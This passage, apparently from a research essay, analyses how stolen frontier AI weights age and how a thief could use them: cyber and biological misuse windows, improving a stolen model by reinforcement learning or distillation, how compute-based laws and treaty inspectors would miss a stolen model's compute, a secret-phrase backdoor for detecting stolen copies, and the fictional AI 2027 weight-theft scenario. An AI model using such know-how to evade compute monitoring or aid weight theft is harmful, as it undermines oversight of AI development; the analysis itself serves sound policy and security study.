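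The test still favored the models in several ways. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists them: no person or AI responded to the intrusion, some Windows protections were off, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than the institute had intended. The institute also switched off the models' safeguards, which makes the test less like an attack by an ordinary customer but more like one by a thief, who could remove them.

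Zero Energy is good evidence that ageing matters when the target is hard. A thief holding GPT-5.6 Sol would have made no progress against that network. Against weaker networks, an older model may be enough. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also cautioned that the result doesn't prove a model could evade a capable security team.

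Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model, is a useful stand-in for an aged stolen model. On The Last Ones it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The British and American agencies that tested it still concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once given network access. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that Kimi K3 solved tasks on a benchmark where every publicly evaluated model had scored zero at the end of 2025, though the best closed models remained more reliable over long operations.

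Real attackers seem to be content with models behind the frontier. The NCSC has seen a significant rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. The attackers combine automated hacking tools with cheap open models, or with access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers. None of the flaws they exploited was new. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* adds that the tools look for systems exposed to the internet and try lists of weak passwords. They can find weaknesses in minutes that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years. These attacks caused intrusions and disruption, and better passwords would have helped defenders more than a newer model.

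Even when a better model finds a flaw, somebody still has to fix it, and that can be slow. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, on the NCSC's annual report, describes energy companies that depend on old systems not designed to be connected to the internet. These systems may be hard to patch or unable to support modern security controls. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began through four familiar routes, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. After the Zero Energy test, Haigh advised organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours, not days, and to take old systems offline if they can't patch or monitor them, though he acknowledged that none of his advice was new.

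Defenders may also lack the newer model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a country whose adversaries attack with frontier models while price, infrastructure or another state's export decision keeps its own defenders from using them. Theft makes this more likely, because a thief could use a stolen American model against a third country that has no access to the original. It wouldn't help that country that the model's owner already has a better one.

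So in cyber the second premise is true of only some targets. A large technology company that patches quickly and monitors its network should grow safer as a stolen model ages, but a hospital or water company with old equipment probably won't.

### Biological weapons

Defending with newer models is harder in biology than in software. A software company can send a patch to millions of computers overnight, but protecting people from a disease takes physical work, such as developing and testing vaccines, building factories, and monitoring for outbreaks. AI can speed up some of this, but researchers running a vaccine trial still have to wait to see whether people fall ill. Pilz and colleagues give the example that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model.

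Toner's suggested defences include broad-spectrum antivirals, vaccines that work against many pathogens at once, and screening of synthetic DNA orders. Screening could begin fairly soon, since it mostly requires rules for companies that sell DNA, but a universal flu vaccine has been a research goal for decades. Until these defences are complete, a stolen model that can help somebody make a biological weapon remains dangerous even if it is outdated.

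It is uncertain how much current models help. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that frontier models have far surpassed PhD-level expertise on its biology questions, where people with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38%. It adds that knowledge alone is far from enough to match the laboratory support a PhD researcher gives. The institute therefore also tests whether models can write laboratory protocols and help when experiments fail, and it reports considerable progress on both.

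The most direct test of practical help was a randomised trial of whether mid-2025 models improved the performance of 153 novices in a wet laboratory, where people handle real biological material. The models had no significant effect on the main outcome. This suggests that test scores can overstate practical help, because a novice may get excellent answers from a model and still fail at the lab work. But the trial doesn't rule out a modest effect, the models it used are now well behind the frontier, and results from novices don't show much about what trained scientists could do.

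In its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, a newer model, Anthropic made the more worrying judgement that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It also judged that Mythos 5 did not cross its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Outsiders can't fully check either conclusion, and Anthropic has some interest in how it describes its own product. Still, well-resourced attackers are the ones most likely to steal the weights, and they would then have the version without safeguards.

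Toner wrote earlier that society had already entered the buffer for models that can help novices create known pathogens. She cited evaluations in which OpenAI judged its models to be "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help. The trial result is a reason to doubt that the mid-2025 models had got that far, but it is a weak reason to delay the defences, which take years to build while the models improve every few months.

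The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* warns that when people can run a model on local hardware, no cloud service can detect a request for help with a weapon, and the same is true of a stolen copy.

Someone other than the thief may use the model for this purpose. A state that already has weapons scientists may gain little from it, and has reason to fear an epidemic spreading to its own people. A terrorist group has fewer such fears but is much less likely to break into a leading AI company. Part of the danger is that the state's copy could leak or an official could sell it. An old model would be almost as useful to the buyer as a new one, if it was good enough in the first place.

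### Surveillance and persuasion

Models that are years old can recognise faces, transcribe calls and pick out messages a government dislikes, so it can monitor its citizens without having a better model than they do. Pilz and colleagues note that face recognition had already reached an error rate of one in 1,000 on one standard test. They use content filters as an example of a practical ceiling, since a much better language model improves a filter only slightly if a simple one already catches most harmful phrases. The same limit applies to a censor looking for forbidden opinions.

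Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance might sustain a totalitarian regime that nobody could dislodge. That danger doesn't shrink as a stolen model ages, but theft may not add much to it either. A state able to steal a frontier model can probably get adequate surveillance software from its own companies or from open-weight models. It would also need enough chips to process a whole population's messages, and stealing the weights doesn't provide those.

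An outdated model keeps its value longer for some kinds of persuasion than for others. A model that writes messages convincing enough to defraud pensioners remains useful until fraud filters or public awareness improve, since pensioners rarely have a model of their own to warn them. Political campaigns and media companies, by contrast, compete for limited attention, and Pilz and colleagues count entertainment among the fields where a small lead can bring outsized rewards. A propagandist with a year-old model might lose an audience to rivals with better ones.

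Defenders also find it hard to use their better models here. Automated systems could detect disinformation on public websites, but protecting people from manipulation in private conversations may require reading those conversations. Many democracies would refuse to do that even if the technology worked well.

### What a decisive advantage would require

The ageing argument reassures governments mainly because it implies that a theft can't decide a contest between states. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of advantage from an AI "superweapon". With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its rivals by other means while nuclear deterrence still held. With a "strategic monopoly", it would also escape nuclear deterrence and could dictate terms to everyone.

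A stolen model is unlikely to give the thief a strategic monopoly by itself, because the owner still has the original and is probably developing something better. The thief can match the owner for a while, but to get ahead it would have to build something the owner doesn't have. That possibility is part of the question of AI research.

Subnuclear dominance is harder to dismiss. One example from Hendrycks and colleagues is a cyberweapon that suddenly and comprehensively destroys a state's critical infrastructure. Whether it works depends on the condition of the victim's power stations and water plants. The victim might own a better model and still be unable to repair thousands of old control systems before the attack. In such a case the thief would need only a few months, if it was prepared to use the weapon at once.

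The cyber tests are weak evidence for such a scenario. The median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, according to Help Net Security. A thousand runs at that price would cost $168,000, a trivial sum for a government. But the test covered one small network without defenders, and stealing an administrator's credentials doesn't by itself cause a blackout. An attacker would have to disable many different systems at about the same time, before the victim reacted, and then face retaliation from a country that still has its own models and, in the American case, nuclear weapons.

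Quieter gains are more plausible. A thief could use the model for a few months to break into many networks, copy documents and leave hidden ways back in. It would keep the documents after the model became outdated, and the access until the victims found it. In the SolarWinds case, which Nevo described, discovery took about 14 months. By the time a better model helped a victim search its network, the thief might already have what it wanted. These gains would not decide a war on their own, but they could give the thief an advantage in one.

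### How much one theft adds

People who worry about theft still face the question of how much worse a theft makes things if an equally capable open-weight model will appear in six or seven months anyway.

Suppose defences against some capability take *D* months to put in place, and an equally capable open-weight model appears after *O* months. A thief who copies the model on its release day can misuse it for *D* months before the defences are ready. Without the theft, the thief would have to wait for the open model, leaving *D* − *O* months, or none if the defences came first. So the theft adds *D* or *O* months of possible misuse, whichever is smaller.

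If *O* is 6.5 months, the theft adds one month of danger for a company that fixes its software within a month, and all of the danger comes from the theft. For biological defences that take three years, the theft adds 6.5 months to the 29.5 months of danger that would have existed anyway, or less than a fifth of the total. When defences are slower, the ageing of the stolen model is less reassuring, but the theft also accounts for a smaller share of the danger.

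Counting only months ignores who is attacking. A theft gives the capability to one state or group, while an open release gives it to everyone, including people who could never have stolen or trained such a model. In Commey's model, release adds the most capability for those least likely to obtain a substitute. Release may therefore be more dangerous than theft, unless the thief is unusually reckless or passes the model on.

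The sum may understate the harm of a theft for two reasons. First, the months the theft adds come at the start, when defenders have done the least. Second, open models may take much longer than six and a half months to match a sudden jump such as Mythos Preview's, which the last section put at about 13 months on one estimate. If the developers of open models never catch up, or stop publishing their weights, *O* has no limit and the theft accounts for the whole of *D*. For a capability in biology, only the thief could misuse it for what could be several years, however old the model had become.

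## Improving a stolen model without a large training run

In the worked example of ageing, the stolen model's score stayed at 167 after the theft, but a thief can improve the model. The third premise, that the thief must train a successor to stay current, therefore depends on how much the thief can improve a finished model and how much computing power that takes.

The thief can give the model better tools and more computing time for each query, train it further on tasks with checkable answers, continue its pretraining on new data, or use its outputs to train another model.

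### Better tools and longer thinking

The improvements that need the least training change the weights little or not at all. A developer can connect a model to a search engine, write software that divides a job among several copies of it, or have it produce many answers and pick the best one. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) collects published results on such techniques and puts them on a common scale, the *compute-equivalent gain*. If a model trained with C FLOP performs as well with the technique as a model trained with C′ FLOP does without it, the gain is C′/C.

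Most of the techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some were worth more than a twentyfold increase. Any extra training typically cost less than 1% of the original run. For example, teaching one model to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools took about 0.1% of its original training compute, and was worth more than a twentyfold increase in that original compute on tests of factual knowledge and maths. Davidson and colleagues calculated these gains from other people's results and had little confidence in any single figure.

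A thief today can't expect gains like those, because companies have since built most of the techniques into their products. Frontier models in 2026 already reason step by step and use tools. But some of that ability comes from outside the weights. Miles Brundage points out in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that a complete AI system may also include an interface, tools and methods that use more computing to get better answers. A thief who has only the weights must first rebuild these other parts.

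The easiest way to improve a stolen model is to let it think longer. Toby Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* found that using 100 times more inference often raises a model's score on a hard test from about 20% to 80%, although some models level off sooner. This requires no training, so monitoring training runs would not detect it. But every question then takes 100 times more compute, so the same chips can do only a hundredth as many jobs. This limit matters most for a country like China, which has far fewer AI chips than the United States.

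### Reinforcement learning on a fixed base

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The developer needs chips, a large supply of tasks and a simulated workplace, such as a copy of a company's code with tests that check whether a repair worked. The model gets better at those tasks and may also improve at similar ones.

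Training tasks are expensive to make, but a government could afford them. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) report that imitation websites for training often cost about $20,000 each and that DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train one of its models. They also believe that the American data company Surge sells to the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai.

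Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that most language models once used about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for everything after it. Around September 2024, researchers found reinforcement learning methods that made extra post-training at least as useful as a proportionate increase in pre-training. In Epoch's illustration, $2 million of the new post-training on top of $20 million of pre-training matches $2 million of the old kind on top of $200 million.

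GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, although it was better at many useful tasks, such as coding. Epoch's explanation is that OpenAI put its effort into post-training a smaller model. A monitor who assumed that a better model always has a larger training run behind it would have misjudged GPT-5.

Kourabi and Patel go further and claim that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released about a month after GPT-4o, scores 130 on Epoch's capabilities index, and GPT-5 scores 150. If Kourabi and Patel are right, about 20 points of progress needed no new base model, compared with the 7.5 points that a thief six months behind gains on the day of the theft.

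Unlike a thief who steals a finished model, though, OpenAI started from a base with almost no RL. DeepSeek's first reasoning model shows how little compute the early stage of RL can take. Its RL took 100,000 hours of chip time, or 3.75% of its pre-training compute, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025). About 42 chips could do that much work in 100 days.

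Later gains require far more compute. Ord estimates that a tenfold increase in RL compute improves a model about as much as a threefold increase in inference compute, and that raising a test score from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times more RL compute, or roughly 15 percentage points per tenfold increase. Companies could manage the early increases because they started with almost no RL compute. Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies total training compute by 5.5.

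How much a thief can add therefore depends on how much RL the owner has already done. Suppose the original model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP in total, and the thief spends another 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 10% more, entirely on RL. Ord's rule of thumb then gives:

| RL's share of the original compute | RL compute before the theft | After the thief's addition | Increase | Gain in test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
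| 1% | 5 × 10^24 | 5.5 × 10^25 | 11 times | about 16 points |
| 5% | 2.5 × 10^25 | 7.5 × 10^25 | 3 times | about 7 points |
| 50% | 2.5 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 | 1.2 times | about 1 point |

Published estimates of post-training compute relative to pre-training vary about as widely as the rows of the table. Kourabi and Patel put post-training at around 5% of pre-training compute for Alibaba's Qwen models and under 5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ord reads a chart from the launch of xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025 as showing about as much RL as pre-training, and he thought in October 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to that point. Frontier models of late 2026 are probably nearer the bottom row than the top one, so a thief would gain much less from general RL than OpenAI did by applying it to GPT-4o.

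The rule of thumb comes mostly from a few OpenAI charts of maths test results, and it may be too pessimistic. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to Ord, stresses that a model given more RL can solve new, harder tasks and that the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls fast.

The point where RL stops paying altogether is also uncertain. In experiments that took more than 400,000 chip-hours, Khatri and colleagues found that success rates follow an S-shaped curve:

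R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the success rate after C units of RL compute, R₀ is the starting rate, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute that produces half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours of one run closely predicted the success rate over the next 50,000. The ceiling depended on the training method and was higher for a larger model. A thief whose own models are smaller could therefore reach a higher success rate by applying the same RL to the stolen model.

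*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found the limit on improvement harder to estimate. A curve that flattens and a straight line against the logarithm of compute fitted its data about equally well, and which one better predicted later results varied between training runs and tests. So a thief, or an intelligence agency estimating what the thief could do, can't reliably tell from early results how much improvement is left.

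### Continuing the main training

The thief can also resume pre-training with new text, but a small amount does little to make the model better overall. Ord notes that each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pre-training compute than the one before. A 10% increase in compute is about a fiftieth of such a step on a logarithmic scale.

Extra training helps a thief much more when they want a model for one field. A good public example is Composer 2, a coding model that the software company Cursor released in March 2026 and built on the weights of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company first continued the pre-training on a large collection of mostly code, then ran large-scale RL on realistic programming jobs.

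Cursor tested the base model and the finished one in its own software:

| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| CursorBench (Cursor's own programming tasks) | 36.0 | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench (jobs on a computer's command line) | 47.3 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (repairs to public code) | 65.1 | 73.7 |

Composer 2 scored above Claude Opus 4.6 (58.2) and just below GPT-5.4 (63.9) on CursorBench. Cursor designed that test and trained the model in the same software, which favours Composer 2. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 may have gained almost nothing over its base model, because Moonshot reports 73.0 for the base in its own software. The improvement on Terminal-Bench is better evidence, since outsiders wrote the test and Moonshot's own figure for the base was only 50.8. A later version, Composer 2.5, ranked third on the independent Coding Agent Index from Artificial Analysis,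 according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

Cursor reached the frontier in one field by starting from Moonshot's weights, and it didn't need Moonshot's training data to improve the model. A thief would be trying to do the same with stolen weights.

But the improvement took a lot of compute. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) quotes Cursor's Lee Robinson as saying that only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the base, so Cursor used about three times as much as Moonshot. For Composer 2.5, which started from the same Kimi weights, The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that 85% of the compute budget went to Cursor's extra training. If the rest was Moonshot's, Cursor used more than five times as much compute as Moonshot.

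These multiples are weaker evidence than they seem that improving a stolen model takes a large training run, because Kimi K2.5 itself took little compute to train by frontier standards. It uses 32 billion of its roughly one trillion weights for each token. If Moonshot trained it on 15 trillion tokens, as in the illustration at the start, the training took 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, at six FLOP per weight per token. Cursor's addition for Composer 2 would then be about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a fifth of the 5 × 10^25 that a thief would use to add 10% to a model trained with 5 × 10^26. A state that steals a very large model could thus use several times as much compute as Cursor did and still add only a small fraction to the original.

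All the measured gains are in programming. The Cursor results give no evidence that Composer 2 became better than Kimi K2.5 at biology or at persuading people. A thief would have to collect data and build tasks for each field it cared about.

### Teaching another model

A thief that lacks chips for inference might want a smaller model. It can have the stolen model write worked answers and train a small model on them. Davidson and colleagues found that learning from a larger model's detailed explanations improved a small model about as much as ten times more training compute would, and used about 2.5% as much compute as the small model's training.

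Customers can do something similar through the owner's public service, but the thief can teach more efficiently. With the weights on its own machines, it can see the probability the model gives to every possible next token, while a customer usually sees only the text. The student can learn to match those probabilities, and nobody can cut the thief off for sending too many queries. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes using the same principle on a single model, where the teacher is the model after reading a hint about a mistake and the student is the same model without the hint.

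The compute can be modest. Suppose a stolen model that uses one trillion weights per token writes one trillion tokens of lessons, and a student that uses 100 billion weights trains on them once:

- Writing the lessons: 2 × 10^12 × 10^12 = 2 × 10^24 FLOP
- Training the student: 6 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^23 FLOP

The total is 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the European threshold. More than three quarters of that total is inference. If each chip sustains 5 × 10^14 FLOP per second, 600 chips could finish the work in 100 days.

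Distillation gives the thief a model that needs less compute to run, so more copies can work at once. The student will rarely be better overall than its teacher. Distillation therefore eases the shortage of inference chips but does little to keep the thief level with the frontier.

### Ten per cent more compute and the law

How laws and inspectors count compute also matters for the stolen model that was trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP and then given 5 × 10^25 more.

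| What someone counts | FLOP | Compared with the EU's 10^25 | Compared with California's 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thief's new computation | 5 × 10^25 | 5 times the threshold | half the threshold |
| All the computation behind the improved model | 5.5 × 10^26 | 55 times | 5.5 times |

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model by the computing power used in its original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. By that count the improved model is far above the threshold. However, the law's duties fall on frontier developers, defined as people who have themselves used, or intend to use, enough computing power on the model to cross that threshold. Someone who added half the threshold to another company's model could argue that the duties don't apply to them.

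The EU's AI Act also uses cumulative compute, and one of its recitals includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning in the total. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 add a separate test for modified models. A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, the limit is 1.7 × 10^26, so a thief who added 5 × 10^25 would be well below it. If the modifier can't know or estimate the original figure, which the owner may never have published, the guidelines use a third of the 10^25 threshold instead. That limit is 3.3 × 10^24, and the same work would be about 15 times the limit.

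A spy or a treaty inspector would have a simpler problem with the same cause. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how inspectors could add up the work done on a data centre's chips and check that the unexplained time left was too short for a forbidden training run. That method counts only the computation done on those chips, so it would miss the computation used to train the stolen model. Under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, the inspectors would find half the permitted amount, while the thief would have a model built with 5.5 times the permitted amount. They could correct the total only if they knew where the weights had come from. Scher and Thiergart focus on pre-training and accept that agreements may later have to cover post-training and inference.

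Still, 5 × 10^25 FLOP is small only by comparison with the original run. In Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, the estimates assume that chips reach 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pre-training but only 5% to 20% in RL. At those rates, and with the H800, an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market, the work would take 100 days on:

- 17,000 to 39,000 chips, if the thief continued the pre-training
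- 29,000 to 117,000 chips, if it did RL

RL is therefore the more demanding choice for the same number of operations, but much of the work is the model attempting tasks, and chips in separate places can do that. Whether anyone would notice is part of the fourth premise.

### What the weights don't contain

Stolen weights give the thief a finished model but not the methods used to train it. Banerjee argued that weights reveal little beyond the architecture, with one exception. If a company trained the model on its own internal documents, a thief might get the secrets out by asking the model for them. He also suspects that anyone able to steal the weights has probably taken many of the secrets too.

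The missing knowledge can include very specific details that no one could learn by looking at a finished model. Khatri and colleagues found that using more precise arithmetic in a model's last layer raised the ceiling on its success rate from 52% to 61%. Cursor found that a faster, approximate method of division made its RL run fail after about a hundred steps, while the exact method worked.

However, the researchers published both findings, so a thief can read them. Much of the know-how for post-training is also public, and a Chinese laboratory that already trains its own reasoning models has plenty of experience. The lack of a recipe would hold back a criminal group far more than it would such a laboratory.

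Even an experienced thief would have to run many experiments on an unfamiliar model. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs use only a minority of the compute that AI developers devote to research and development. Epoch also says that testing is slower and more expensive on larger models, and thinks this is partly why OpenAI didn't apply its new methods to a model the size of GPT-4.5. The best models to steal may therefore be the hardest to improve. The 5 × 10^25 FLOP in the example covers only the final run, and the trial and error before it could use more compute than the run itself.

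Cursor had help that a thief wouldn't get. Moonshot described the arrangement as an authorised commercial partnership, with Fireworks AI hosting the model for RL (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). A thief could study Moonshot's open model like anyone else, but would have to figure out a stolen closed model without help.

The thief also couldn't safely offer the stolen model to the public. Banerjee notes that an owner could train a model to respond to a secret phrase and then try the phrase on a suspicious service. A thief that hides the model to avoid detection has no customers and so gets no data from them, and Kourabi and Patel name user data as one of the sources of good RL tasks.

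### The owner improves its copy too

While the thief works on the stolen model, the owner is working on the original, with the training code, the tasks and a head start. So improving the stolen copy doesn't by itself close the gap to the frontier. In the worked example, the frontier rises by 1.25 points a month, so a thief would have to add as much every month to stay level.

OpenAI may have kept up about that pace on one base model for more than a year. But Ord estimates that this took about ten times more RL from o1 to o3 and another ten times from o3 to GPT-5. A thief whose stolen model had already been through heavy RL would have to scale up from a much larger amount.

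A smaller improvement still helps. In the example, the thief's own programme catches up with the stolen model after six months, and every 1.25 points added to the stolen model delays that by one month, so adding five points extends the window to ten months. This assumes that the thief's own programme continues at the same speed. If the thief diverts chips and engineers from it, the programme will slow down, and the thief will have gained less from the theft than it seems.

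The window could be longer in a single field. A thief that only wants the best possible hacking model can put all its resources into that skill, as Cursor did with programming. The third premise is then wrong for at least the first several months, because the thief can stay near the frontier without training a successor from scratch.

The premise becomes more plausible over a longer period. Cursor built Composer 2.5 from the same Kimi weights as Composer 2, with 25 times more synthetic tasks, and the SWE-bench Multilingual score rose from 73.7% to 79.8%. Rather than plan a third model on those weights, Cursor announced that it was training a much larger one from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times more total compute.

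## Using a stolen model to speed up the thief's own AI research

A thief who eventually has to train a new model, as Cursor did, could still use the stolen one to speed up the work. How much time that saves depends on how much AI research the stolen model can do and how many chips the thief has.

### From GPT-4 to an automated researcher

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for this worry in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought GPT-4's weights would do little for China without the recipe for training the model. He feared that China would later steal a model able to do an AI researcher's job, just before an *intelligence explosion*, a period in which AI systems build better AI systems at an accelerating pace. China could then automate its own AI research at once, even if it had been far behind, and he expected any American lead to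 vanish.

On this view, stolen weights become much more valuable once models can do useful research. The leaks of LLaMA and the Mistral model are then poor guides to the effects of a future theft, because neither model could run a research project.

Aschenbrenner also responded to the view that America would stay just ahead anyway. He argued that China might build larger data centres, so matching American models could be enough for it to win. He also argued that a lead of one or two months would leave no time to make the most powerful systems safe, while a lead of one or two years might. The first argument doesn't describe the present, since China has far less AI computing power than the United States. The second doesn't depend on who has more chips, and it means that a theft can do harm even if the thief never takes the lead.

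He didn't estimate how much faster a stolen model would make Chinese research. His claim that the lead would vanish assumes that the model can do nearly all of the work and that China can run enough copies of it.

### The fictional theft of Agent-2

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, leads the field, and a Chinese one, DeepCent, is about six months behind. OpenBrain's model Agent-1 initially speeds up the company's algorithmic progress by 50%. Chinese leaders consider stealing Agent-1 but decide to wait for a better model because they expect to get only one chance.

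In the AI 2027 scenario, China steals Agent-2 in February 2027, when the model can triple the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress. The thieves use an insider's credentials to access about 25 servers and copy roughly 4% of the model from each, finishing in under two hours. OpenBrain notices the transfer too late to stop it. The US responds with cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do no serious immediate damage.

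By August, DeepCent is using the stolen model and has trained it further. It is now two months behind OpenBrain, partly because a spy has passed on the design of the next models. Its AI systems make algorithmic research 10 times faster, compared with 25 times at OpenBrain. Kokotajlo and his co-authors still describe DeepCent as progressing at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has fewer chips.

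DeepCent's lag falls from six months to two, but it trails by more capability in August than it did before the theft. By June, OpenBrain's overall progress is about five times faster than normal, so two months at that pace cover ten months of ordinary progress. Without the theft, DeepCent would have fallen much further behind.

The story is a forecast by people with relevant experience, drawing on trend data and about 25 tabletop exercises. It is evidence that the mechanism is coherent, but its multipliers are guesses. In the *AI Futures Model* (2025), Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than in its earlier model, largely because it now expects smaller research speed-ups before that point.

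### How much of the gain a thief would keep

The thief's gain depends on its lag, L, and its research speed-up, m, which is how many times faster its AI progress runs with the stolen model. The illustrative calculation below holds the frontier's pace fixed and assumes that m stays constant until the thief's own models match the stolen one.

An ordinary month is the progress the frontier makes in one month at its usual pace. On the day of the theft, the thief's own programme is L ordinary months behind the stolen model.

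- Without the stolen model, the programme advances one ordinary month per month and matches that model after L months.
- With it, the programme advances m ordinary months per month and matches it after L/m months.

The thief therefore gets there earlier by

gain = L − L/m = L(1 − 1/m)

| Speed-up (m) | Months until the thief's own models match the stolen one (L = 6) | Gain kept (L = 6) | Gain kept (L = 13) |
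|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5 | 1 month | 2.2 months |
| 1.5 | 4 | 2 months | 4.3 months |
| 2 | 3 | 3 months | 6.5 months |
| 5 | 1.2 | 4.8 months | 10.4 months |

In the earlier worked example, the benefit of the theft fell to zero after six months. Here, a thief with m = 2 reaches every later stage three months sooner than it otherwise would have. At 1.25 index points a month, that lead is about 3.75 points on Epoch's index, half the thief's gain on the first day.

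The formula probably overstates the gain, because the stolen model adds less as the thief's own models approach it. Suppose the speed-up falls evenly from m to 1 as the gap closes. The thief then needs L × ln(m)/(m − 1) months to catch up. If L = 6 and m = 2, catching up takes 4.2 months, which leaves a gain of 1.8 months. If m = 1.2, the gain is about half a month.

Aschenbrenner's fear corresponds to a different case, in which the thief's research stays m times faster permanently while the frontier continues at its usual pace. A thief L months behind would then catch up after L/(m − 1) months. A six-month gap would take six months to close if m = 2, and two and a half years if m = 1.2. With Banerjee's hypothetical GPT-8, which makes research five times faster, it would take six weeks. But this case assumes that the owner doesn't use its own model to speed up its research.

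### The owner has the model too

In practice the owner will use the original for the same purpose, and with a head start. Suppose the thief's own models start six months behind, measured in progress at the old pace, and the model doubles the pace of both programmes. The thief's models stay the same amount of progress behind, though the frontier now covers that distance in three calendar months. Without the theft, the thief would have continued at the old pace while the owner moved twice as fast, and after six months the gap would have grown to 12 months of progress at the old pace.

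As AI speeds up AI research, stolen models go out of date sooner, but a lagging country also loses more by not having the best model. A government could therefore face a rival with more reason to steal models, even though each one stays current for less time.

The owner also gets the next model first. In the *AI 2027* scenario, OpenBrain has Agent-3, which makes algorithmic progress four times faster, within about a month of Agent-2 being stolen. The thief has only the smaller speedup from Agent-2 until it trains its own successor.

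A thief's m also depends on which models its researchers could use without the theft. Chinese developers have their own models and, as the American agencies complained in September, can query American ones on a large scale. Stealing a model that is already on sale therefore adds only a little, while stealing an unreleased research model would add far more.

Companies may well hold back models with advanced coding or research skills. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen expected companies or governments increasingly to keep such models for internal use, most commonly because a public release would help competitors. Ten of the 25 also mentioned scarce chips, since a company can't use the same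 chip to serve customers and do research at the same time. One estimated that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million of researchers' pay.

Field and colleagues' sample isn't representative. They invited 182 people and found many participants through papers or workshops on self-improving AI. Still, the commercial reasons for holding back a model that does research are easy to understand, and each makes the model more worth stealing.

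### Why faster work is not the same as faster progress

Estimates of how much AI helps researchers often measure different things. A company may count how much code its staff produce, how quickly its training methods improve, or how quickly its models get better overall, and only the last is m. In a post for METR (2026), two researchers who co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* blamed much of the confusion in this debate on conflicting definitions of self-improvement.

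Faster coding speeds up research only to the extent that coding was slowing it down. Suppose half of a project's time goes into writing code and analysing results, and the other half into waiting for experiments. If AI makes the first half four times as fast, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5/4 = 0.625 of the original time, so research runs 1.6 times as fast. Even if coding and analysis were instant, it would run only twice as fast. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has met a version of it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, because Claude now produces code so fast that human code review has become the constraint.

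The next conversion is from better methods to better models. Developers improve models through both more computing power and better algorithms, and Kokotajlo and his co-authors attribute about half of progress to each. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) cites growth rates consistent with this split. The world's AI computing capacity has doubled every seven months, and better algorithms have halved the computing needed for a given level of performance every eight. *Effective compute*, the product of computing capacity and algorithmic efficiency, therefore doubles every 3.7 months.

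If AI makes algorithmic progress *a* times faster and leaves the growth of computing power alone, overall progress speeds up by roughly

m = (1 + a)/2

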